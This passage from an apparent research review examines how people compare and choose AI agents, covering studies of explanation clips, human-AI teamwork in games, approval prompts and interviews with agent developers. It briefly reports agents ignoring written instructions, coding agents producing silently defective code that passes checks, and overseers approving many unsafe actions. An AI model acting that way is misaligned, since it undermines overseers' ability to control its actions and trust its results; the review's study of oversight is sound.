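People judging pairs did little better than chance with random clips. But each method supplied only six clips, so each clip received about 20 answers. That is enough to show that these six searched clips were clearer than these six random ones. It is much weaker evidence of how far searched clips usually beat random ones, since another six random clips might have happened to be clearer. The 240 pairwise answers also came from only 40 people, so they aren't independent, and Du and colleagues report no significance tests.

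People ranked three robots correctly 65% of the time, which is less often than the pairwise results would suggest. If they had judged each pair independently and been right 95% of the time, they would have got the whole order right 86% of the time. The ranking task used different start and goal positions, which may have made its clips less clear. People may also have had trouble combining three clips in their heads, which a designer with several candidates could avoid by writing down a verdict after each pair.

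### When one clip decides the answer

Selected clips can also mislead people. Amitai and Amir had 74 people choose between Frogger agents, again in three pairs. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, compared with 50,000 for an agent with half as much training and 55,000 for an agent with a shorter view of oncoming cars. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other saw DISAGREEMENTS videos, which show both agents on screen from the moment their choices differ.

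The HIGHLIGHTS group often chose the wrong agent, even though the expert scored about twice as much as either rival. Their written reasons suggest that the expert looked indecisive. One person preferred the half-trained agent because it "seems to have a plan and is going with it". Amitai and Amir suspect the cause was a single clip in which the expert's frog leapt between logs as if undecided.

The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs, but the choice of clips may not be the only reason. Participants in this group saw both agents together instead of in separate videos. They also watched two videos per pair, one with each agent in the lead, so they saw each agent in ten clips instead of five. Du and colleagues avoided both problems by showing the robots in pairs and using the same number of clips for each method, so their results are better evidence that the choice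 of clips matters.

The researchers who proposed the interestingness elements tested how much the type of clip changes people's impression of an agent. They showed 82 people clips of three Frogger agents side by side, calling the agents "players" so that people would assume they were human. The researchers chose the clips in 11 different ways, and each person saw clips chosen in six of those ways. People then said where each player spent its time and where it needed practice, and rated its overall ability. The researchers analysed the answers of 77 people.

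No type of clip worked for every agent. The researchers scored the gap between people's answers and each agent's actual record from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. These are some of the gaps for the question about where the agents spent their time:

| Clips shown | Best-performing agent | Far-sighted agent | Water-fearing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-value moments | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Lowest-value moments | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
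| Uncertain choices | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| One of each of six kinds | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The mixture was never the best choice for any of the agents, but it never did very badly. It had six clips, though, while the others in the table had four. Even so, a designer who doesn't yet know what sort of agent they have would be wise to ask for a mixture.

### How small a difference people can see

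A display that helps people tell an expert agent from a beginner may not help them tell two experts apart. *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) introduces the term *explanation resolution* for the smallest difference between agents that an explanation lets people see. The idea comes from microscopy, where resolution is the shortest distance at which two points still look separate.

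The researchers needed agents that differed by controlled amounts. They trained a neural network to play a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which a player wins by getting four in a row on a nine-by-four board. They then made worse copies by adding random noise to one layer of the network at a time. The original and five of these copies played each other, with 1,000 games for each pair, to establish the true ranking. The best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst won 503.

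Ten people then had up to two hours each to rank the six agents. They chose which agents should play each other, stepped through the games move by move, and could consult three displays of how an agent had scored every square on the board.

Two of the ten people ranked all six agents correctly. On average, people put 2.9 agents in the right place, compared with 1 for guessing. Seven people placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst, but only three correctly placed the third-best agent, and only three the fourth-best. The tournament results explain this difference, since the best agent beat the worst in 975 of 1,000 games, while the third beat the fourth in only 526. One of the two people with a perfect ranking was confident about the top and bottom agents but said "these middle guys are a little fussier".

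Watching many games quickly seems to have worked better than studying fewer in depth. Four people took the quick approach, typically watching 13 games at about three minutes each, and placed 4.25 agents correctly on average. The five who studied fewer games in more depth placed only 2 correctly. Both perfect rankings came from the first group. One of those two people watched 34 games, and the weaker agent won 24% of them, including a game in which the worst agent beat the best. Someone who had seen only that game would have ranked those two agents in the wrong order. One person in the second group ranked the best agent third after seeing it once, in a game it lost.

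This is at most a hint, because the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, but it is consistent with the case for repeated runs in benchmark tests. People who watched many games often said that nothing in the explanation had helped them, and Dodge and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations. The resolution they measured may therefore have come more from seeing which agent won than from the explanation displays.

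Du and colleagues' participants had a similar experience when ranking three robots. After watching random clips, 80% agreed that it was easy to tell the worst robot from the middle one, but only 35% agreed that it was easy to tell the middle one from the best. When the clips were found by searching for differences between the robots, those figures were about 70% for the worst and middle robots and about 80% for the middle and best. Searching for differences therefore seems to help most when both agents are fairly good, which is also when a designer most needs help.

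### Accepting or rejecting an update

Designers often have to choose between an agent's current version and an update. Solomon and colleagues had 280 people make this choice. In each of five rounds, participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The software then picked a new version from a bank of trained policies to fit their corrections. Participants watched the old and new versions side by side and decided whether to accept the change. They had some reason to favour the update because they had asked for it, but they knew it could make the agent worse.

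One group watched clips of both versions on the layout they had just corrected, another on a random layout, and a third on the layout where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no clips and received every update automatically. In this group, 65% of updates raised the agent's average score over 18 test layouts, so someone who accepted every update would be right about two-thirds of the time but would also accept all the harmful ones.

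| Correct judgements | Contrastive clips | Clips of the original layout |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates, judged by the average over 18 layouts | 72.7% | 42.0% |
| Helpful updates, judged on the original layout alone | 77.7% | 89.8% |

People who watched the original layout accepted more than half of the harmful updates. Many of these updates may well have fixed the mistake the person had complained about but made the agent worse elsewhere. Contrastive clips were better than clips of the original layout for judging overall performance, but worse for judging that one layout. They also beat random side-by-side clips for judging overall performance, so putting the two versions next to each other wasn't enough.

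After the five rounds, people could let the agent play for a bonus or play themselves. The contrastive group handed over to the agent most often, but the difference was statistically clear only against the random-clip group. The contrastive group also had better agents by then, averaging a score of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random-clip group and 8.11 for the group without clips. It was the only group in which the people who handed over had better agents than those who didn't. This is a sign of *calibrated trust*, meaning reliance on an agent that matches how well it performs.

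The statistical tests appear to treat each person's five decisions as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But this would be unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points.

The method's practical value is less clear. Choosing the clips requires both versions' scores, and anyone who has those scores can compare the averages without watching the clips. Contrastive clips would be most useful if the score left out something people cared about, but this experiment couldn't test that because it used the score to decide which judgements were correct.

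### Where contrast did not help

The evidence that contrasting agents helps people is much weaker when they are judging what an agent prioritises. In a second experiment by Amitai and Amir, 45 people compared simulated cars trained with different rewards and said which of two cars showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. Each person saw both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS videos.

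People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS on one pair of cars, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips misleadingly showed the distance-keeping car staying in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though the difference could be due to chance. Amitai and Amir claim only that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for helping people pick the better agent, which is disappointing for a designer choosing between a fast car and a cautious one.

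Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found no advantage for contrastive explanations. They asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze from a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Some trees described the agent's complete policy. Others described only how it differed from the simple policy of a character called Alice, which people had memorised. Wherever the two policies matched, these trees ended in an instruction to do the same as Alice.

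People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was smaller. They also found small complete trees easier. When the contrastive tree was smaller, neither kind had a significant advantage. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of tree.

These results don't contradict those from the experiments with clips, because the tasks were different. Side-by-side clips show both agents at once, whereas these people had to remember what Alice would do. They were also predicting one agent's moves rather than choosing between two agents. But predicting an agent's next move is a large part of an overseer's job. A list of changes from the previous version may help a designer decide whether to install an update but may be a poor way to teach overseers how the new version behaves.

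Clips may not be the best format. In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson gave 232 people a video summary of Pac-Man agents, an explanation based on data about the agents' play, or both. They had to predict the agents' next moves, identify risks to the agents and assess the agents' overall abilities. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, although the most helpful format depended on the context. Data can show how often something happens, which a handful of clips can't, so it makes sense for a designer to ask for both.

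### Confidence and satisfaction

People's confidence poorly reflected how well they had chosen. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amitai and Amir found no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction between their two methods, even where accuracy differed greatly.

Satisfaction ratings were just as uninformative in Solomon and colleagues' experiment. There was no real difference between the average ratings for contrastive clips (4.90) and clips of the original layout (4.98). People even rated the original layout higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Pierson also found that people's reported trust in an assessment didn't directly correspond to their performance.

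In some experiments, though, confidence rose with accuracy. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised both on the closest pair of Pac-Man agents. Du and colleagues' participants called the choice "very easy" in 56% of their answers with searched clips and 28% with random ones, and they did choose more accurately with the searched clips. But designers can't tell from their confidence alone whether their accuracy has risen too. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

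Designers would do better to test themselves, and Dodge and colleagues' way of making worse copies of an agent could help. A developer could add noise to a copy of one candidate's network, confirm with a benchmark that the copy is worse, and include it in the comparison without identifying it. If the designer can't pick out the copy, the clips are too coarse to separate agents that differ by that amount. A buyer would need the developer's help because the method requires access to the network.

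### What counted as the better agent

The researchers needed a right answer to mark people against, and in most cases it was a score in a game.

| Experiment | People | What they decided | Standard for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | 40, then 48 | Which Pac-Man agent should play for them | Average game score |
| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | 74 | Which of two agents was better | Average score over ten games |
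| Amitai and Amir, driving | 45 | Which of two cars showed more of a trait | The rewards used in training |
| Du and colleagues | 40 | Which robot was better, and the order of three | Average reward per run |
| Dodge and colleagues | 10 | The order of six agents | Wins in a tournament |
| Solomon and colleagues | 280 | Whether to accept an update | Average score over 18 layouts |

A game score can favour the wrong agent if the designer cares about safety. In the trial of the interestingness elements, cars hit the far-sighted Frogger agent significantly less often than the others because it crossed the road more cautiously, although the best-performing agent got much further in the game. A designer who needed an agent to work near traffic might reasonably prefer the far-sighted one, but an experiment that used game score to decide which agent was better would count this choice as a mistake.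 The Pac-Man players who turned down the best agent because it took risks had a similar concern, and Amir and Amir scored their choice as wrong.

Even for simple questions, the answer counted as correct can be doubtful. The same trial measured how much practice an agent needed in each part of the game by how often it died there. The water-fearing agent never died on the river, so by this measure it needed no practice there, even though it couldn't cross the river. In Amitai and Amir's Frogger experiment, the two weaker agents' scores of 55,000 and 50,000 are averages over ten games each, and a gap that small may not mean that one agent was better.

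Du and colleagues' standard comes closest to measuring safety around people, because the crowd robot's reward penalises collisions, though a robot can still have a good average reward despite some collisions. The researchers asked people which robot was better, and might have got different answers if they had asked which one people would rather walk past.

The differences between the agents were also large. The middle Pac-Man agent scored 21% more than the weakest one, and Du and colleagues' best robot earned more than twice as much as their worst. None of these experiments tested whether people can tell an agent that injures someone once in 1,000 runs from one that does so once in 2,000. Clips could hardly show that difference, since an accident might look much the same whichever agent caused it.

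Most of the participants were online workers who had just learned the rules of a game, and few had experience choosing agents. Dodge and colleagues recruited ten people through flyers, two of whom had a background in computer science. An experienced designer has more time and knows where the agent will work, which should help. But the researchers often screened out people who struggled or rushed. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 participants (41%) for failing practice questions. Nobody screens the buyers of a delivery robot this way, so some of them may do worse than the participants did.

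### Choosing between language-model agents

Experiments with language-model agents can use people's real tasks. In a study described in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), people supplied recordings of their own chats with coding agents. They predicted which of three agents would do best, then read side-by-side replays in which a simulated version of themselves worked with each agent. They ranked the agents again before learning which was which.

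Many of the lessons participants drew were about working with the agent. They noticed differences in how the agents asked questions, listened and explained, and these affected which agent they preferred. Eleven participants planned to choose a model to suit each task, for example by starting with a smaller one. Four planned to change how they instructed agents, such as by giving context earlier.

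Hiding the agents' names until the end keeps reputation out of the ranking. The design's weak point is the simulated user, because the replay no longer compares the agents fairly if one gets a helpful hint and another doesn't. Participants were asked to mark each message from their simulated selves, which at least helps the researchers find such cases. The ranking also records what people prefer, and they could prefer an agent that explains itself well over one that writes safer code.

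*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) also relies on written records. Thirty people read logs of earlier interactions and judged the agents as if they themselves were users with a task to finish and limited resources. In some questions they compared two agents, and in others they judged a simulated week of use, which let them assess a track record rather than a single task. Twenty-six of the 30 had used language-model agents before, so they were closer to likely users than most of the people who judged Pac-Man and Frogger.

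The amount of material to review is a much bigger problem than it was with games. *Atlas* (2026) reports a study in which 14 people reviewed runs by a research agent, though they weren't choosing between agents. The average run lasted 84 minutes and contained about 170 artifacts, including the literature the agent had retrieved. A designer comparing three such agents on ten tasks, with five runs of each, would have 150 runs and more than 25,000 artifacts to review. Someone or something has to choose which of these the designer sees, and an unlucky choice, like the clip of the hesitant frog, could discourage the designer from choosing the best agent.

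## Experiments in which people work with the agent

Few of the people in those experiments had to work with the agent they chose. Other researchers have paired people with each candidate agent and measured how well each team performed, which Bansal and colleagues say designers should maximise. Early experiments of this kind mostly used cooperative games, where both partners share one score.

### Agents that practised with copies of themselves

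Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen. The team earns 20 points for each three-onion soup it cooks and delivers. Many game-playing agents learn by *self-play*, practising with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games, where a human opponent's mistakes only help the agent, but in a cooperative game those mistakes hurt both players. In one example, the agent expects its partner to make the best choice and goes for a shared reward of 8, but the person chooses differently and both get 1.

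Sixty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk each played in five kitchen layouts with one of three agents. One agent had learned by self-play, another had trained with a population of similar agents, and the third had trained with a program that imitated human players. People scored significantly more with the third agent than with either of the others. It did better in three layouts and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest.

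The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves but were rigid with people. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another they kept walking into the person until the person gave way. Some people learned which route the agent always took and stayed clear of it. Carroll and colleagues suspect this adaptation is why the gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. A team score can therefore make a bad partner look acceptable when the person is doing all the adapting.

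The same problem shows up in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected the average scores that earlier researchers had reported for two-player games. Three of the agents had results with all three kinds of partner:

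| Agent | How it chooses moves | With its own copy | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI | Fixed rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

A designer who chose by how well each agent scores with a copy of itself would pick SAD+AUX over Intentional AI, even though SAD+AUX scores almost six points less with people. The test conditions behind these scores differed, so small gaps between agents mean little, but those differences can't easily explain SAD+AUX's drop from 24.0 with a copy to 9.2 with people.

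In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained better partners without recording any human games. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and finished. They then trained a new agent to play well with all these versions, so it had to cope with beginners and with experts who had different habits.

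In the experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of its rivals, including one that had practised with imitated humans. Practising with weaker partners was essential. In simulated tests with an untrained partner, the new agent's team delivered 8.6 soups per game, while the team of an otherwise identical agent that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 1.0. A buyer could ask which partners an agent practised with, and include beginners in any trial.

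### Preferring the agent that scores no better

Siu and colleagues also ran a Hanabi experiment in 2021. Twenty-nine people each played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that averages 23.0 points when paired with a copy of itself. Nobody knew which agent was which. The team scores didn't differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, said they understood it better and thought it was the better player.

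Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored much lower with it. One person scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Two others who had scored at least 20 points more with Other-Play did the same.

People's comments suggest that they disliked Other-Play because they couldn't make sense of it. After it ignored several hints, one person said "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Experienced players rated it especially badly, perhaps because they rely on conventions that it didn't follow. Some people reported a low mental workload with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate, so designers can't assume that a low workload rating is a good sign. The experiment had only 29 people, so it could have missed a modest difference in score, but the difference in preference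 was clear.

Strouse and colleagues found a similar mismatch between performance and preference for two of the weaker Overcooked agents, one trained with a population of other agents and the other with models that imitated humans. People delivered about as many soups with each, but they significantly preferred the agent trained with the human imitations.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked what such preferences depend on. They used a game called Coins, in which two players are each assigned a colour and collect coins of both colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. They trained selfish agents and considerate ones, then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones.

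Across three experiments, 501 people rated how warm and competent the agents seemed. In the first, everyone played with all four agents and compared them in pairs. The ratings explained about 44% of the variation in people's preferences, while participants' own game scores explained about 36%. In the third, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The odds of staying with the agent roughly doubled with each additional unit of perceived warmth, but perceived competence made no clear difference.

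In the first two experiments, people preferred agents that seemed less competent. McKee and colleagues hadn't expected this and left the explanation to later work. The preference may come from the rules of the game, since a competent selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins than a clumsy one does.

Warmth was a fairly good guide in Coins because the considerate agents actually treated their partners better. It could be a much worse guide for language-model agents, which can be polite whether or not their work is sound.

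### When people and AI beat the better of the two

An overseer is only useful if the person and the agent together do better than the agent would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023. All of these experiments had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

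$$
g \approx \frac{\text{average with both} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}
$$

with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | $g$ |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, when that was the person | +0.46 |
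| The better of the two alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two alone, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, in creation tasks | +0.19 |

People generally did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing, is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although results were significantly better in creation tasks than in decision tasks. Results varied widely between experiments.

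Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, and together they reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 81%, and together they reached 90%.

If people had followed the AI on a random 78% of the hotel reviews and their own judgement on the rest, they would have scored 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 = 69%, the same as they actually did. They may therefore have been unable to tell when to overrule it. On the birds, however, a random mix could never have beaten 81%, as people did, so they must have had a good sense of when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging whose answer to trust.

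In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Many designers plan to oversee agents in a similar way, and these results suggest that such oversight will lower accuracy once the agent is better at the task than its overseer. But accuracy counts every error equally, and an overseer who wrongly overrules a few good decisions could still be worth having if they also stop one that would injure somebody.

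The finding has held up with newer systems, though not in every subset of the evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g$ = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

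In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, so dividing the work seems more promising than having both do all of it. This is only a correlation, but it fits the theoretical case for an agent that an overseer can leave alone on most tasks and check on a recognisable few. Explanations and confidence ratings made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

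### Supervising language-model agents

Most of that evidence concerns people who receive advice or help with a task. An overseer of a language-model agent often has to approve actions, which can be harmful in combination even when each is harmless alone. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send emails, but not to email those records to a stranger.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested what an approval request should show. With each type of request, people judged 120 unsafe actions and 120 legitimate ones:

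| What people saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional approval prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| A log of what the agent had done, in order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts in a consequence-oriented display | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The conventional prompt gave little protection, since people using it approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The new display may have helped more than the log, but the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost one in four unsafe actions.

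Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, far more than would be expected in real use. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did here, replacing the conventional prompt with the new display would prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests. It would also lead people to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests, or roughly 190 for each unsafe action stopped. That could be acceptable for an agent that controls a bank's payments but far too many for a calendar assistant.

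How an agent fails affects whether its overseer notices. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a silent defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites this experiment for its finding that overseers felt confident while missing silent defects. The same people readily noticed the visible failures, and some misread evidence of a silent defect when they saw it.

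The result supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. A designer can apply this advice by sorting each candidate agent's failures into those that trigger an alarm and those that don't.

Supervising can also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents using websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as trick questions or bad default settings. People who supervised an agent avoided more dark patterns than people who used the sites themselves, but they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen, found the work more demanding and were less aware of the manipulation. An overseer might therefore steer the agent past a dark pattern without realising that the site is untrustworthy.

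It is less clear how much it helps to tell overseers about an agent's weaknesses in advance. People can learn some of them through practice. The Overcooked players worked out where the self-play agents would walk, and Hanabi scores rose from the first set of three games to the second. But practice reveals only the failures that occur during it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) suggests that later experiments could give people explicit information about a tool's error patterns. Until there is better evidence that such briefings work, a designer would be unwise to choose an agent with a known dangerous weakness and rely on a warning alone.

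### Three criteria that pick different agents

A designer could go by the agent's solo score, people's preference or the joint result. In a two-player game, the nearest thing to a solo score is how an agent does with its own copy or how much it collects for itself. These criteria often disagree:

| Candidates | Solo score favours | People prefer | Joint result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi: SAD+AUX or Intentional AI | SAD+AUX, by 11.4 points | – | Intentional AI, by 5.8 points |
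| Hanabi: Other-Play or SmartBot | Other-Play, by 1.1 points | SmartBot | Neither clearly |
| Coins: selfish or considerate agent | Selfish agent | Considerate agent | Considerate agent, in games between agents |
| Clinical audits: GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4, by 0.3 percentage points | – | Sonnet 5, which needs less human review |

Scores from testing a model alone are the easiest to obtain but the least informative about how well it works with people. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how accurately models answered benchmark questions alone with how accurately people answered them with the models' help. Accuracy on the usual kind of test, in which the model only picks a letter, differed from the joint accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. A model's accuracy alone on a question was also only weakly correlated (about 0.26) with how much it helped a person answer it.

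The joint result can also mislead if it is a single number. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a game in which people and agents pursued targets together. One agent ignored its human partner and scored well itself, but people did worse with it than with any other agent. When targets were scarce, it still produced the best team score, narrowly ahead of an agent designed to be more considerate. A designer who looked only at the team score would choose an agent that gets in its partner's way. Recording the person's contribution separately would reveal the problem.

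People's preferences are the weakest evidence of safety, because people can like an agent that hides its mistakes, and bystanders' preferences aren't counted. Preferences are still useful as a warning. Someone who stops trying to cooperate with an agent after three card games is unlikely to supervise it carefully for a year. Among agents that meet the safety limit, it therefore makes sense for designers to prioritize the joint result and investigate any agent that people strongly dislike. If two agents produce similar joint results, as Other-Play and SmartBot did, designers have good reason to pick the one people understand.

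### Short sessions and rare failures

The games were short. Strouse and colleagues' participants spent a minute on each one, and nobody in the Hanabi experiment played more than three scored games with the same agent. More recently, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also used short games, with 73 people trying six Overcooked agents for 200 time steps per game. Such sessions can show that an agent is a confusing partner, but they are too short to show the loss of skill and attention that Bainbridge described.

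Agents also change faster than researchers can run experiments on them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plans and oversaw its work on tasks such as preparing itineraries and making currency transactions, but the agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its mistakes may have little in common with those of the agents a designer would consider now.

Rare failures are the hardest to study. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 70% chance that it won't happen in an experiment where 36 people each complete ten tasks. Researchers therefore plant failures, as they did in the approval and coding experiments. But seeing an error every few minutes gives participants a reason to stay alert that real overseers don't have.

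A designer could plant failures at a more realistic rate during a trial deployment by occasionally adding a harmless fake request to an overseer's normal queue. Suppose an overseer handles 100 requests a day, one in 200 is fake, and they catch about 80% of the fakes. Measuring their catch rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 61 fakes, or four months of daily work. Ten overseers would see that many in under two weeks, but their average catch rate might hide one person who approves everything.

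## Interviews and surveys of people who choose agents

In those experiments, researchers decided which agents people compared and what people could see of each agent. Designers at work choose their own candidates and tests, and most of the evidence on how they choose comes from interviews and surveys.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents on language models and ran an online survey, all between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, but only 86 described an agent in production or in a pilot, and the main results use those 86. Nearly every question was optional, so many percentages rest on far fewer answers:

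| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| Agent runs at most four steps | 47% | The same 60 |
| People help to evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| Another language model helps to evaluate it | 52% | The same 31 |
| Team uses a closed model, such as Claude or GPT | 85% | 20 interviewed teams |
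| Team uses the model without further training | 70% | The same 20 |
| Team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | The same 20 |

Pan and colleagues report that 74% of agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but the survey asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system. The 74% is therefore the share who used at least one manual method, such as expert review (23 of 31), whether or not they relied on it most. The question was in an optional second part of the survey, so the 31 who answered it may be unusually conscientious. Even in a random sample, the margin of error would be about ±15 percentage points for the 74% and ±12 for the 68%.

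### How teams pick a model

The interviewed teams mostly chose a model by testing the most powerful ones they could get and keeping whichever did best on their own task. Price rarely determined the choice, because running even an expensive model cost little compared with the time of the nurses or engineers it was helping. The three teams with open models chose them for reasons such as a very high volume of work or rules against sending sensitive data to another company.

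Seventeen of the 20 teams also wrote their own software around the model, so they selected only one part of the configuration from the market and designed the rest.

Fifteen teams evaluated their agents without a set of tasks with known answers. They relied on A/B tests (giving different users different versions and comparing the results), user feedback and monitoring. Some had little alternative. For example, a team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of a mistake only when money goes missing or a patient's approval is late. These methods can show which version users prefer, but they seldom measure consistency or robustness separately from average success.

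Many teams started with a pilot among their own employees, where errors do less damage and an expert is close by. Employees were the main users of 52% of the 67 deployed agents for which respondents answered the question. This is a sensible first step, though teams learn little from it about how an agent will treat customers or bystanders.

Teams can find it hard to switch models after choosing one, because their prompts and tests come to depend on its behavior and can break with a newer model. One team kept old models running alongside their replacements for this reason. Bansal and colleagues measured a similar incompatibility in classifiers, but here the update disrupts the surrounding software as well as the overseer.

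### What developers say about choosing

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them very experienced programmers. The interview guide included questions about how they chose an agent for a task, what tradeoffs they faced, and whether they looked at leaderboards, model cards or benchmarks. The published findings are about oversight and include no tally of the answers, such as how many of the 17 had ever consulted a leaderboard.

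A few details are relevant to how people choose agents. Thirteen of the 17 listed more than one agent they used, so many of them could make a new choice for each task. One developer hadn't chosen, because another team had set up the agent and probably picked the model. Another developer often gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, although both could have made the same mistake.

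The developers said more about *a priori control*, the limits and instructions they set before a run begins. All of them saw a need to constrain agents, but they put very different amounts of work into it. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly revised a file of instructions that explained the project to the agent. A third left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little real control, and one said that an agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. An agent may ignore a written instruction, so it is a much weaker limit than a setting that the software enforces.

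Dhanorkar and colleagues found three other forms of oversight. In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent draft a plan and split the job into small pieces. In *real-time monitoring*, which these developers rarely did, the developer watches the agent work. In *post hoc review*, the developer checks the result, often with shortcuts such as skimming it or treating passed tests as proof that the code is right.

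Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements and competition between firms. Most participants also had generous budgets, so cost had little effect on how they supervised agents. Developers who pay for every run might check less or choose a cheaper agent.

People choosing a model may rely more on colleagues' opinions than on published scores. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. One picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Eight people is a small sample, and six of them were students. A colleague's recommendation carries information about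 real use that a benchmark lacks. But if everyone in a lab copies the first person's choice, their agreement may reflect only that person's informal trial of one product.

### How one city compares models

The City of Amsterdam has studied its own choices more systematically, though of language models rather than agents. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of its staff, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even technical staff found leaderboards hard to use and couldn't relate a benchmark score to their own project. They also said that if they saw raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the top model, even if another would do the job equally well and suit the city's other aims better. Some teams wanted political guidance on sensitive projects because they didn't see the choice as purely technical.

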